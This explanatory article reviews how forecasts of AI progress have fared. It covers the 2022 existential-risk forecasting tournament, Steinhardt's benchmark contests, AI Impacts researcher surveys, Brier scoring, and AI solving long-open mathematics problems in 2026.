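# How forecasts of the direction of AI development have fared and why policymakers misjudge them

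## What is being forecast and how a forecast is scored

AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence will be able to do, by when and with what consequences, specifically enough that later events can confirm or refute the prediction. Computer scientists have done it since the 1950s. Economists, company leaders and governments have joined them since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and enough of the forecast dates have now passed to compare predictions with outcomes. AI systems gained most capabilities sooner than forecasters predicted. Forecasts that AI would barely change national economic statistics have been more accurate so far. The forecasters were answering different questions, which helps explain why the two results differ.

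### Four things people forecast

People forecast capability (what the best system can do), adoption (who uses it, and for what), economic effect (what happens to output, wages and jobs) and political response (what governments and regulators do about it). Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, separate the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it, from its deployment in widely used products, and both of these from measurable effects on productivity, labour markets or national security. They usually use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. They point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may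 both be correct. The lags can be long. American factories began to adopt electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. But software spreads faster than dynamos did, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so the lag for electric power is a poor guide to how long the lag for AI will be.

Radiology shows how little a correct forecast of one thing says about the next. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than they did within five years. He hedged slightly. "It might be ten years," he added, in the wording that Inside Story reprinted. On capability, narrowly read, he was right and even a little slow. In 2017 a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of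 radiologists, as Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, recounts, and companies have since built models that beat radiologists at hundreds of diseases on benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which developers score AI systems. (Outside the benchmark the models do worse. Accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from another hospital.)

Adoption lagged, with 48% of radiologists using any AI by one 2024 estimate. The implied economic forecast failed outright. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training posts in 2025, and *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported about 10% more active radiologists than a decade earlier, at an average salary of $571,000. Part of the reason is that radiologists do more than read images. Reading took 36% of their time in a 2012 study of three hospitals, though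 the share may well be higher for those who now work remotely. Cheaper, faster imaging also brought more scans to read. The rules favoured human radiologists too. The US Food and Drug Administration holds software that works without a doctor to a much higher standard, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, pays only if a licensed physician does the final read. Someone who knew in 2016 exactly how good the models would become could therefore still have been wrong about adoption and employment.

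According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, Hinton now thinks he misjudged the pace but had the general direction right. The direction of AI development covers both pace and shape. Pace is how soon a stated capability or effect arrives. Shape is which abilities come first, by what method, at which companies, and whether progress comes in steps or smoothly. Economists often use "direction" more narrowly, for the choice between replacing workers and assisting them. Hinton was wrong about direction in that sense too, since AI has so far mostly assisted radiologists.

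Early forecasts about computer chess were wrong about both timing and direction. In 1957 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Several of his colleagues also believed that whoever built a successful chess machine would have found the core of human intellect, according to Muehlhauser (2016), a review of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. The machine that eventually beat the champion could do little else. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had described both kinds of error in 1963. He wrote that people extend the past along a straight line while technology grows exponentially, and that they predict "faster railroad trains" while overlooking the aeroplane.

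### Probabilities, medians and most likely dates

"AI will pass this test by 2028" is a hard forecast to learn from, because the speaker may have meant near certainty or only a fair chance. A probability forecast puts a number on it, say 70%. For a timeline, a forecast of when some level of capability will arrive, the forecaster can spread 100% over the possible years. Here an invented forecaster does so at the end of 2026:

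| Year of arrival | Chance | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 12% | 47% |
| 2030 | 10% | 57% |
| 2031 | 8% | 65% |
| Later or never | 35% | |

The mode, or most likely single year, is 2027. The median, the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance, falls in 2030. The same person also thinks it 80% likely that 2027 will pass without the event. In timelines like this one the mode tends to come before the median, because an arrival can slip by decades but cannot happen before today. (For a group, the median forecast is the middle answer, and it can hide a very wide spread.)

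Readers confuse the mode with a firm prediction most easily when the forecast is a story. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress then accelerates. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median to 2028 before publication, but the story stayed in 2027 because that was still his modal year and because it "would be annoying to change". The group later explained the difference between a modal year and a median arrival date in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

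Detail makes the misreading worse, because people often find a vivid sequence of events more believable than a bare date. Yet a story with ten steps, each 90% likely given the steps before it, has only about a 35% chance of happening as told (0.9¹⁰). Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are worth working through even when any particular one is unlikely.

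A conditional forecast has the form "if A, then B", such as "if Congress passes a certain law, a certain company will delay its next model." If A never happens, nobody can score the forecast. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, count scenarios as conditional forecasts because a scenario describes only what would follow if its conditions held. Conditional forecasts are probably the most useful kind for officials. Sarma and colleagues observe that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does not help an official judge whether a given policy would raise or lower that chance, and they think this is one reason governments have made so little use of forecasts.

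### The Brier score

No single outcome refutes a 70% forecast. Over many forecasts one can check calibration: of all the events to which someone gave 70%, about seven in ten should have happened. The usual overall measure of accuracy is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For one yes-or-no question it is

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Take an invented forecast of 70% that an AI system will pass a certain exam by December. If the system passes, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it does not, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower is better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time, so an average above 0.25 is worse than a shrug. (Some writers add up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles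 every figure.)

Squaring the error rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. Suppose the true chance of the event is p and the forecaster states f. The expected score is p(f − 1)² + (1 − p)f², which simplifies to (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when f equals p. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.21. One who says 90% to sound decisive can expect 0.25, no better than someone who always says 50%. The second term, p(1 − p), depends only on the question. It is largest when p is 50% and small when the outcome is nearly certain, so two people's scores can be compared fairly only on the same questions.

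A forecast also cannot be scored until its outcome is known, and Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. A good score on questions that resolve within months does not establish skill over decades. For example, superforecasters, people with a tested record of unusually accurate short-term predictions, underestimated the pace of AI progress in a 2022 tournament.

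### Two simple rivals

Forecasters should have to beat at least two simple rules, because a score of 0.15 (lower is better) is unimpressive if such a rule would have scored 0.10. One is "no change", the forecast that next year will look like this year. For events, the equivalent is the base rate, or how often similar events have happened before. The other is trend extrapolation, which continues a measured series at its recent rate.

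Suppose the best AI system scored 20% on some benchmark last year and scores 40% now. A forecast of no change gives 40% for next year, a straight line gives 60%, and another doubling gives 80%. An expert predicts 50%, and the result is 75%. The expert's error of 25 points is smaller than the 35 points for no change, but larger than the 15 for the straight line and the 5 for doubling. Yet one more doubling after that would put the score at an impossible 160%, so anyone who extends a trend must still choose the right curve and know where it must level off.

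Which rule is harder to beat depends on what is being forecast. National output and employment usually move slowly, so a forecast that they will keep roughly their usual course is hard to beat. AI capabilities have recently moved so fast that a forecast that continues the trend is the harder one to beat. Neither rule helps much with predicting the shape of progress. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by "grind" (a great deal of work and money) from progress by insight. Trends are better suited to predicting grind. Their best example is Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which averages out the efforts of many engineers. Their example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis in mathematics, then still unproved, for which they thought any predicted date would need a far wider margin of error. Anyone who extrapolates from computing power to human-level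 AI assumes that no insight is missing, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often left out the argument for that step.

### Predictions before 2016

People who distrust AI forecasts often quote Simon's prediction that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date the line to 1965, the year of his book *The Shape of Automation*, but Muehlhauser traced it to 1960, so the deadline was 1980. Simon was badly wrong about capability but largely right about work. His next point, which people seldom quote, was that employers would still give people the jobs in which their relative advantage was greatest. For example, if computers do arithmetic a thousand times faster than bookkeepers but take dictation only a hundred times faster than stenographers, firms will employ relatively fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. He was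 wrong about stenographers, but Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judged that his account of how people and machines would divide the work had held up remarkably well, including his view that eyes, hands and legs would be harder to replace than problem-solving. Simon also dismissed the fear that automation would cause mass unemployment, in a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1966.

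The other commonly cited forecast is from Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, who supposedly told *Life* magazine in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was "from three to eight years" away. Minsky vehemently denied saying it, and the reporter was careless enough to call Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky did write in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence "will be substantially solved", which was also too optimistic but much vaguer. Other computer scientists were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 of them, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years and 42% thought it would take more than 50. Muehlhauser went back to the original sources to check whether the field had always been overhyped, as people often say when they want to discount a new forecast. He found that hype about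 human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, which are programs for narrow commercial tasks, and AI researchers themselves introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984 to warn against inflated expectations. One period of hype half a century ago is a much weaker reason to discount every new forecast than a constant habit of exaggeration would be.

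From 257 predictions made since 1950, Armstrong and Sotala took the 95 that dated human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint where someone had given a range. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. They concluded that experts added nothing, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained with both men's agreement that this conclusion came from misreading a spreadsheet. The column they had taken to mark experts recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, so the futurist Ray Kurzweil, among others, appeared on both sides of the comparison. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again by profession, 54% of those from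 people working specifically on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27% from other AI researchers and 13% from people outside AI and futurism. Forecasts therefore did differ by profession, though most groups still favored dates around twenty years away. AI Impacts, in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, found that predictions from before and after 2000 put AI about equally far ahead, which means that the expected date had moved later as time passed. Only the six predictions from before 1980 were clearly more optimistic.

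## The 2022 tournament that expected slower AI progress

Most early predictions about AI came from individuals who named a date and lost little if they were wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, was more careful. It asked 169 superforecasters and experts for probabilities on 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and offered money for accuracy. Participants made their last changes by 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Thirty-eight of the questions had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups had expected much less progress in AI than occurred, according to the Institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

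### How the tournament worked

The economist Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier tournaments identified the first superforecasters, began planning the tournament in 2021. Karger explained their reasons in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). People often cited the estimates of existential risk in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, but those came from one person. Karger and Tetlock could not find a large group that had answered the same precisely worded questions. They spent about six months on the definitions alone.

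Superforecasters had earned that name by accurately forecasting foreign elections, protests and the price of gold. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2011 to 2015 tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, as evidence that scoring people's forecasts can identify superforecasters. There was little evidence that their skill would carry over to a technical field like AI.

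About 500 people applied to be experts and the organisers chose 80, of whom 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks, 9 on climate and 15 on general long-run risks. The other 89 participants were superforecasters. (88 superforecasters answered the main questions on AI risk, so there cannot have been only 80 of them, as some accounts say, including *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), which swap the two totals.) Karger called the experts a convenience sample, meaning people willing to spend four months on the project. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

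The tournament had four stages:

1. Each person forecast alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and then revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other.
4. Each team read the forecasts of other teams and revised once more.

Every participant answered the main questions about existential risk and a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. Participants wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts. Teammates voted on whose comments had helped most, and the winners received cash prizes.

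For questions with early deadlines, the organisers set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030. They used a scoring rule that, like the Brier score, rewards people for stating what they believe. Participants could not collect a bonus for being right about 2100, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for distant questions. Participants gave their own forecast, then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and earned more the closer those predictions came. In a separate experiment with 1,500 members of the public, Karger and colleagues had found that people who predicted superforecasters' answers were about as accurate on short-run questions as people paid for accuracy, and more accurate than people with no incentive.

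The arguments changed few minds. About half the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, found some excellent and others like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He still thought the participants had engaged more deeply than those in any comparable study. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy, 2023) reports that they typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

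### Steinhardt's earlier contest

The participants had a warning from an earlier contest. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started it in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy, with a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark. He asked forecasters to predict the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, later appeared in the tournament. MATH, which Steinhardt's group had built, consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and the system must produce the answer itself. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, from high-school to professional level.

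The best score on MATH was then 6.9%. Forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and slightly more than 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported that the score in June 2022 was 50.3%. On MMLU, forecasters expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. On the other two benchmarks, progress was somewhat faster than forecast for video recognition and somewhat slower for resisting deliberately misleading images.

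The forecast for MATH missed by so much partly because of luck. Google published the record-setting model, Minerva, on the day the question closed, and the previous record was about 7%. If Google had waited a day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But Minerva would still have reached the forecast for 2025, about 50%, three years early, so the forecasters would still have underestimated the pace of progress.

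Steinhardt considered whether he had hired bad forecasters or given them a bad tool. Hypermind limited how wide a distribution they could enter, which could have made them look more confident than they were. But he had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, to forecast the 2026 MATH score using software without that limit. The group thought it about 75% likely that AI in 2026 would still score below the level Minerva reached in 2022.

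One participant in the 2022 tournament quoted Steinhardt's results to the others as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". But the news took time to spread. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above what Minerva had already scored. Steinhardt concluded that they had failed to predict Minerva, and that the experts may have looked better only because they heard about it in time. The superforecasters had raised their forecasts considerably by the final round.

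In July 2022 Steinhardt also published his own forecasts for the following summer. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reported that by summer 2023 the best score on MATH was 69.6% and OpenAI's GPT-4 had set the record on MMLU. Both results were well inside his range, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. The paid forecasters on Hypermind again underestimated progress on MMLU, even though they had an extra month and could read Steinhardt's published reasoning.

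In the same post, Steinhardt made an early check of the tournament's forecasts for 2024. The results were still a year away, so he used Metaculus's newer forecasts in their place. A well-calibrated forecaster's 95th percentile should be too low only 5% of the time, but Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the 2024 MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that it would exceed the AI experts'. The chances for MATH were 25% and 15%. Steinhardt therefore ranked the AI experts above the superforecasters and both below Metaculus, though he had only two benchmarks to go on. A year earlier he had guessed that AI researchers would do worse than professional forecasters, but he had been thinking of remarks made in hallways. He now thought that researchers forecast better when they had to write down numbers for money.

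(Some people already knew part of the answer. One person who took part in both contests commented under Steinhardt's post that they had stayed out of the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did.)

### Four forecasts about AI

The institute's accuracy report compared the forecasts with what happened on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the International Mathematical Olympiad. QuALITY consists of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. The Olympiad is the leading mathematics competition for school students, and about one contestant in twelve wins gold. AI systems reached gold level there in July 2025.

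| Test | Superforecasters' probability for the actual outcome | Experts' probability for the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If gold counts as 1, the superforecasters' Brier score for the Olympiad is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95, and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84. The worst possible score is 1, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The two scores are close because both groups gave gold a low probability. The difference is larger in betting terms, since at odds that matched each group's forecast, a winning $1 bet on gold would have paid about $43 against the superforecasters and about $12 against the experts.

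An event with a probability of 2.3% happens about once in 43 times, so the Olympiad miss alone could have been bad luck. Bad luck is a less likely explanation when the other three forecasts missed in the same direction. But the four misses were not independent, because all four results depended on progress in large language models. Anyone who underrated those models in 2022 was likely to miss on every forecast.

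The experts' lead may also reflect the answers of only a few people, because participants answered only some of the shorter-run questions. For example, nine AI experts answered the question about when "advanced AI" would arrive. The superforecasters expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, and the experts expected $65 million. Before the end of 2024, Karger said he thought both figures would prove too low, especially the superforecasters'.

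Forecasters did better in a later survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the survey's median forecasts were mostly close to the actual results.

### The other questions

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across the 38 resolved questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

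Individual participants did not beat either simple rule, "no change" or trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A strict forecast of "no change" would have ruled out an Olympiad gold and scored 1, worse than either group, but few questions were like that one. It was therefore possible to score well on average over the 38 questions and still be badly wrong about AI.

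The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that it beat a forecast of no change, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. A median improves on individual forecasts when some are too high and others too low, because their errors partly cancel. It helps much less when nearly everyone errs in the same direction, as they did on AI benchmarks.

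Participants overestimated progress on climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their advantage on AI may therefore come partly from a general optimism about their own subjects, not only from better knowledge of them.

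Open Philanthropy found that participants in a separate Metaculus tournament on AI had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies, but that error could have been due to chance.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The organisers had hoped that accuracy on the early questions would help people decide which group to believe about the distant ones, where the groups disagreed sharply. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Clancy treated the tournament as the gold standard for forecasts of biological catastrophe when he estimated whether faster scientific progress is worth its dangers, but his results depended heavily on which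 group's forecasts he used.

The early results did not settle the matter, because participants' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of the various long-run risks. Karger had expected a muddled result. He and his colleagues compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found that the two groups had made much the same short-run forecasts. If people who disagree about 2100 make the same forecasts for 2024, events in 2024 cannot show which of them is right. In a follow-up project, 22 people with extreme views, one side putting the risk from AI at 25% and the other at 0.1%, looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring them closer together. They expected the best question to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

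Reciprocal scores, which measure how well participants predicted other people's answers, do not show which group to trust either. Hadshar reports that the participants with the best scores tended to give lower estimates of risk, and that superforecasters outscored experts. Anyone who took a high score as a sign of accuracy would have favoured superforecasters, who did worse than experts on the AI benchmarks. Their lead in reciprocal scores came from predicting one another's answers, which may only mean that they know each other well.

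Some long-run forecasts were also inconsistent. In an unpaid survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but a 3% chance that this would happen by 2100. Any such growth by 2070 would also count as growth by 2100, so the second probability cannot be lower.

The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the five AI experts who answered gave it 9%.

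## Surveys of AI researchers and the early solution of open mathematics problems

The tournament's AI experts were 32 volunteers. Katja Grace, who had corrected Armstrong and Sotala, wanted to know what the whole field expected. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, her research project, AI Impacts, surveyed people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. Most of the questions stayed the same, so the answers show how opinion in the field changed. Respondents spent much less time on their answers than the tournament's participants did. The 2023 survey took them about 16 minutes, and they were paid $50.

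### How the surveys arrive at a date

The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) defines as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They also had to consider feasibility, not adoption, and assume that science would continue without major disruption. "Every task" is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI set, since those require only the ability to do most economically valuable work.

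Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i gives to arrival by year t. The published date is the year in which the average, F(t), reaches 50%. It can differ from the middle answer of the group. Suppose a third of respondents are sure that such machines will not arrive this century. The other two thirds must then be 75% confident, on average, before F(t) reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls, so a difference of a year or two means little. (The date from the 2022 survey was 2059 in the first report and 2060 in the later paper.)

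| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance that machines can do all tasks | 50% chance that machines can do all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for all tasks moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey of AI researchers that a different team ran in late 2019, which also arrived at 2060. That team resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents and found that their date had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

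The forecast date moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The surveys were fourteen months apart, and OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between them. The 2023 survey covered six conferences and journals instead of two, but this does not explain the shift, because respondents from the original two gave a date within about three months of the others'. Only 15% of those contacted in 2023 replied, and people working in industry were less likely to reply than academics. The response rate in 2022 was similar, at 17%.

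In the year between the two surveys, researchers' forecast for when machines would do everything moved 13 years earlier, but their forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. The expected dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Researchers already expected most of these tasks within about ten years, which left less room for change, but ChatGPT may also have changed their general sense of how close AI was more than their view of any one problem.

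The fourth survey, in December 2024, had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that they saw advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

### All tasks and all occupations

A smaller group of respondents estimated when machines could do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the forecast date for occupations was later than the one for tasks by 77 years in the 2016 survey, 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023.

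Grace and colleagues do not know why. Only the respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues undisrupted. Those asked about occupations had also just estimated when four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated, and had named another job that they thought would be among the last to go. The jobs they named were most often in computing and mathematics, the category closest to their own work. Thinking about specific jobs, such as a surgeon's, may have made it harder for them to believe that machines will soon do everything.

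A subtler change in wording also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents were given probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years, while the other half were given years and supplied the probabilities. In 2023 the first method gave a forecast of 17 years until machines could do all tasks, and the second gave 34. Grace and colleagues also asked people how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they entered it. Extending that rate in a straight line gave a median of 19 years. The same survey therefore produced estimates of 17, 19, 24, 34 or 93 years, depending on how the question was asked.

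The change between surveys is more trustworthy than any of the dates. In 2022, the two methods combined gave a wait of 37 years. In 2023, even the method that gave the later date put the wait at 34 years.

Wording most influences people with no settled opinion, and few of these researchers had one. Only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when such machines would arrive. Grace and colleagues take this as reassurance that people with strong views about AI's future had not dominated the survey. It also means most respondents were estimating a date for something they had seldom considered. About 200 of them gave a lower chance of arrival by a later year than by an earlier one, which is impossible, and Grace and colleagues had to discard those answers.

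### How the 2016 milestones turned out

Researchers' forecasts for specific tasks can already be checked, unlike a forecast of 2047. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, published in the magazine Asterisk in June 2023, the writer Scott Alexander compared the median date researchers gave in 2016 for each of 32 milestones with what had happened. He judged the forecasts "just right" overall, with six milestones reached sooner than the researchers expected and six later. The researchers correctly predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and they also got the year right for AI playing poker well enough to win the World Series. AI's continued failure to beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds was the only outcome outside their 90% range.

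Nine milestones on the same list came sooner than respondents to the 2022 survey expected, and none came later. Eight of the nine fell outside the 90% range. Some had already happened when the researchers answered. For instance, the median respondent expected a program to beat champion poker players in 2027, but Pluribus had done so in 2019.

Respondents may have assumed that a survey would not ask about things AI could already do. Alexander tested whether this explained their errors by looking at ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a few months after the survey closed. His judges ruled that ChatGPT met five milestones that no earlier system had met. Respondents had predicted that these would take between four and ten years.

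Alexander suspects that AI researchers forecast well in 2016 and badly in 2022 because many of them choose a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. In both years they put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, medium ones five to ten, and hard ones about fifty. The predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later between the surveys, although six years had passed. If he is right, some of the accuracy in 2016 was luck. Someone who always says "seven years" about a certain kind of problem will be exactly right if asked seven years before it is solved, but six years off if asked one year before. The order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to achieve the tasks also had almost no relation to the order in which it did (a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match).

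When Alexander made his check, about two thirds of the dates from 2016 were still in the future. The most distant were in mathematics. Researchers had expected AI to prove theorems fit for top journals in 2066 and, in 2051, to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition for university students. By 2022 they had moved the first date to 2037 and the second to 2027, larger shifts than for anything else on the list. These changes were in the right direction, but researchers still expected original mathematics to be one of the last things AI would do.

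### A long-unsolved problem

In 2023 AI Impacts added a harder task. Given a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, AI would have to solve one "without more input from humans". The examples included the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. By 2023 mathematicians had solved one of them. The task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

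VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported that the 2023 respondents thought AI was 27 years away from solving open mathematics problems. That put the date at about 2050, three years after they expected machines to outdo people at every task. The two dates do not strictly conflict, since people had not solved these problems either. The writer Benjamin Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the median was about 2054 in December 2024. This was slightly later than the 2023 forecast, even though Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July. The change may be noise, since only about 250 people had answered each such item in 2023.

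Seventeen months after the December survey, AI solved a problem of this kind. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, and nine outside mathematicians verified it, The Decoder reported that month.

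Then, in September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems. The problem is to determine whether the standard equations for the flow of liquids and gases always have smooth solutions or can break down.

Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is another of the Millennium problems. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Michael Rubinstein's separate computer checks, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed this result and a broader one. Armstrong and Sotala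 had used proving the Riemann hypothesis as their example of progress by insight.

The Riemann proof does not quite fit the survey's wording, because Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The unit distance problem carries no million-dollar prize, but the survey item allowed any long-standing unsolved problem. Both results came in 2026, so the median forecast of 2054 was about 28 years too late whichever result one counts. By Todd's account, AI had solved hundreds more important open problems by October 2026, so the early success is unlikely to have been a fluke, although a 50% date of 2054 does leave some probability for 2026.

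### Forecasts made a year before the proofs

The survey's respondents answered in 2024 and had little time to think, but a panel that answered in August and September 2025, after AI had won gold at the Olympiad, also expected a long wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports how likely 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public thought it was that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem, an easier test than solving one without human input. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public largely agreed.

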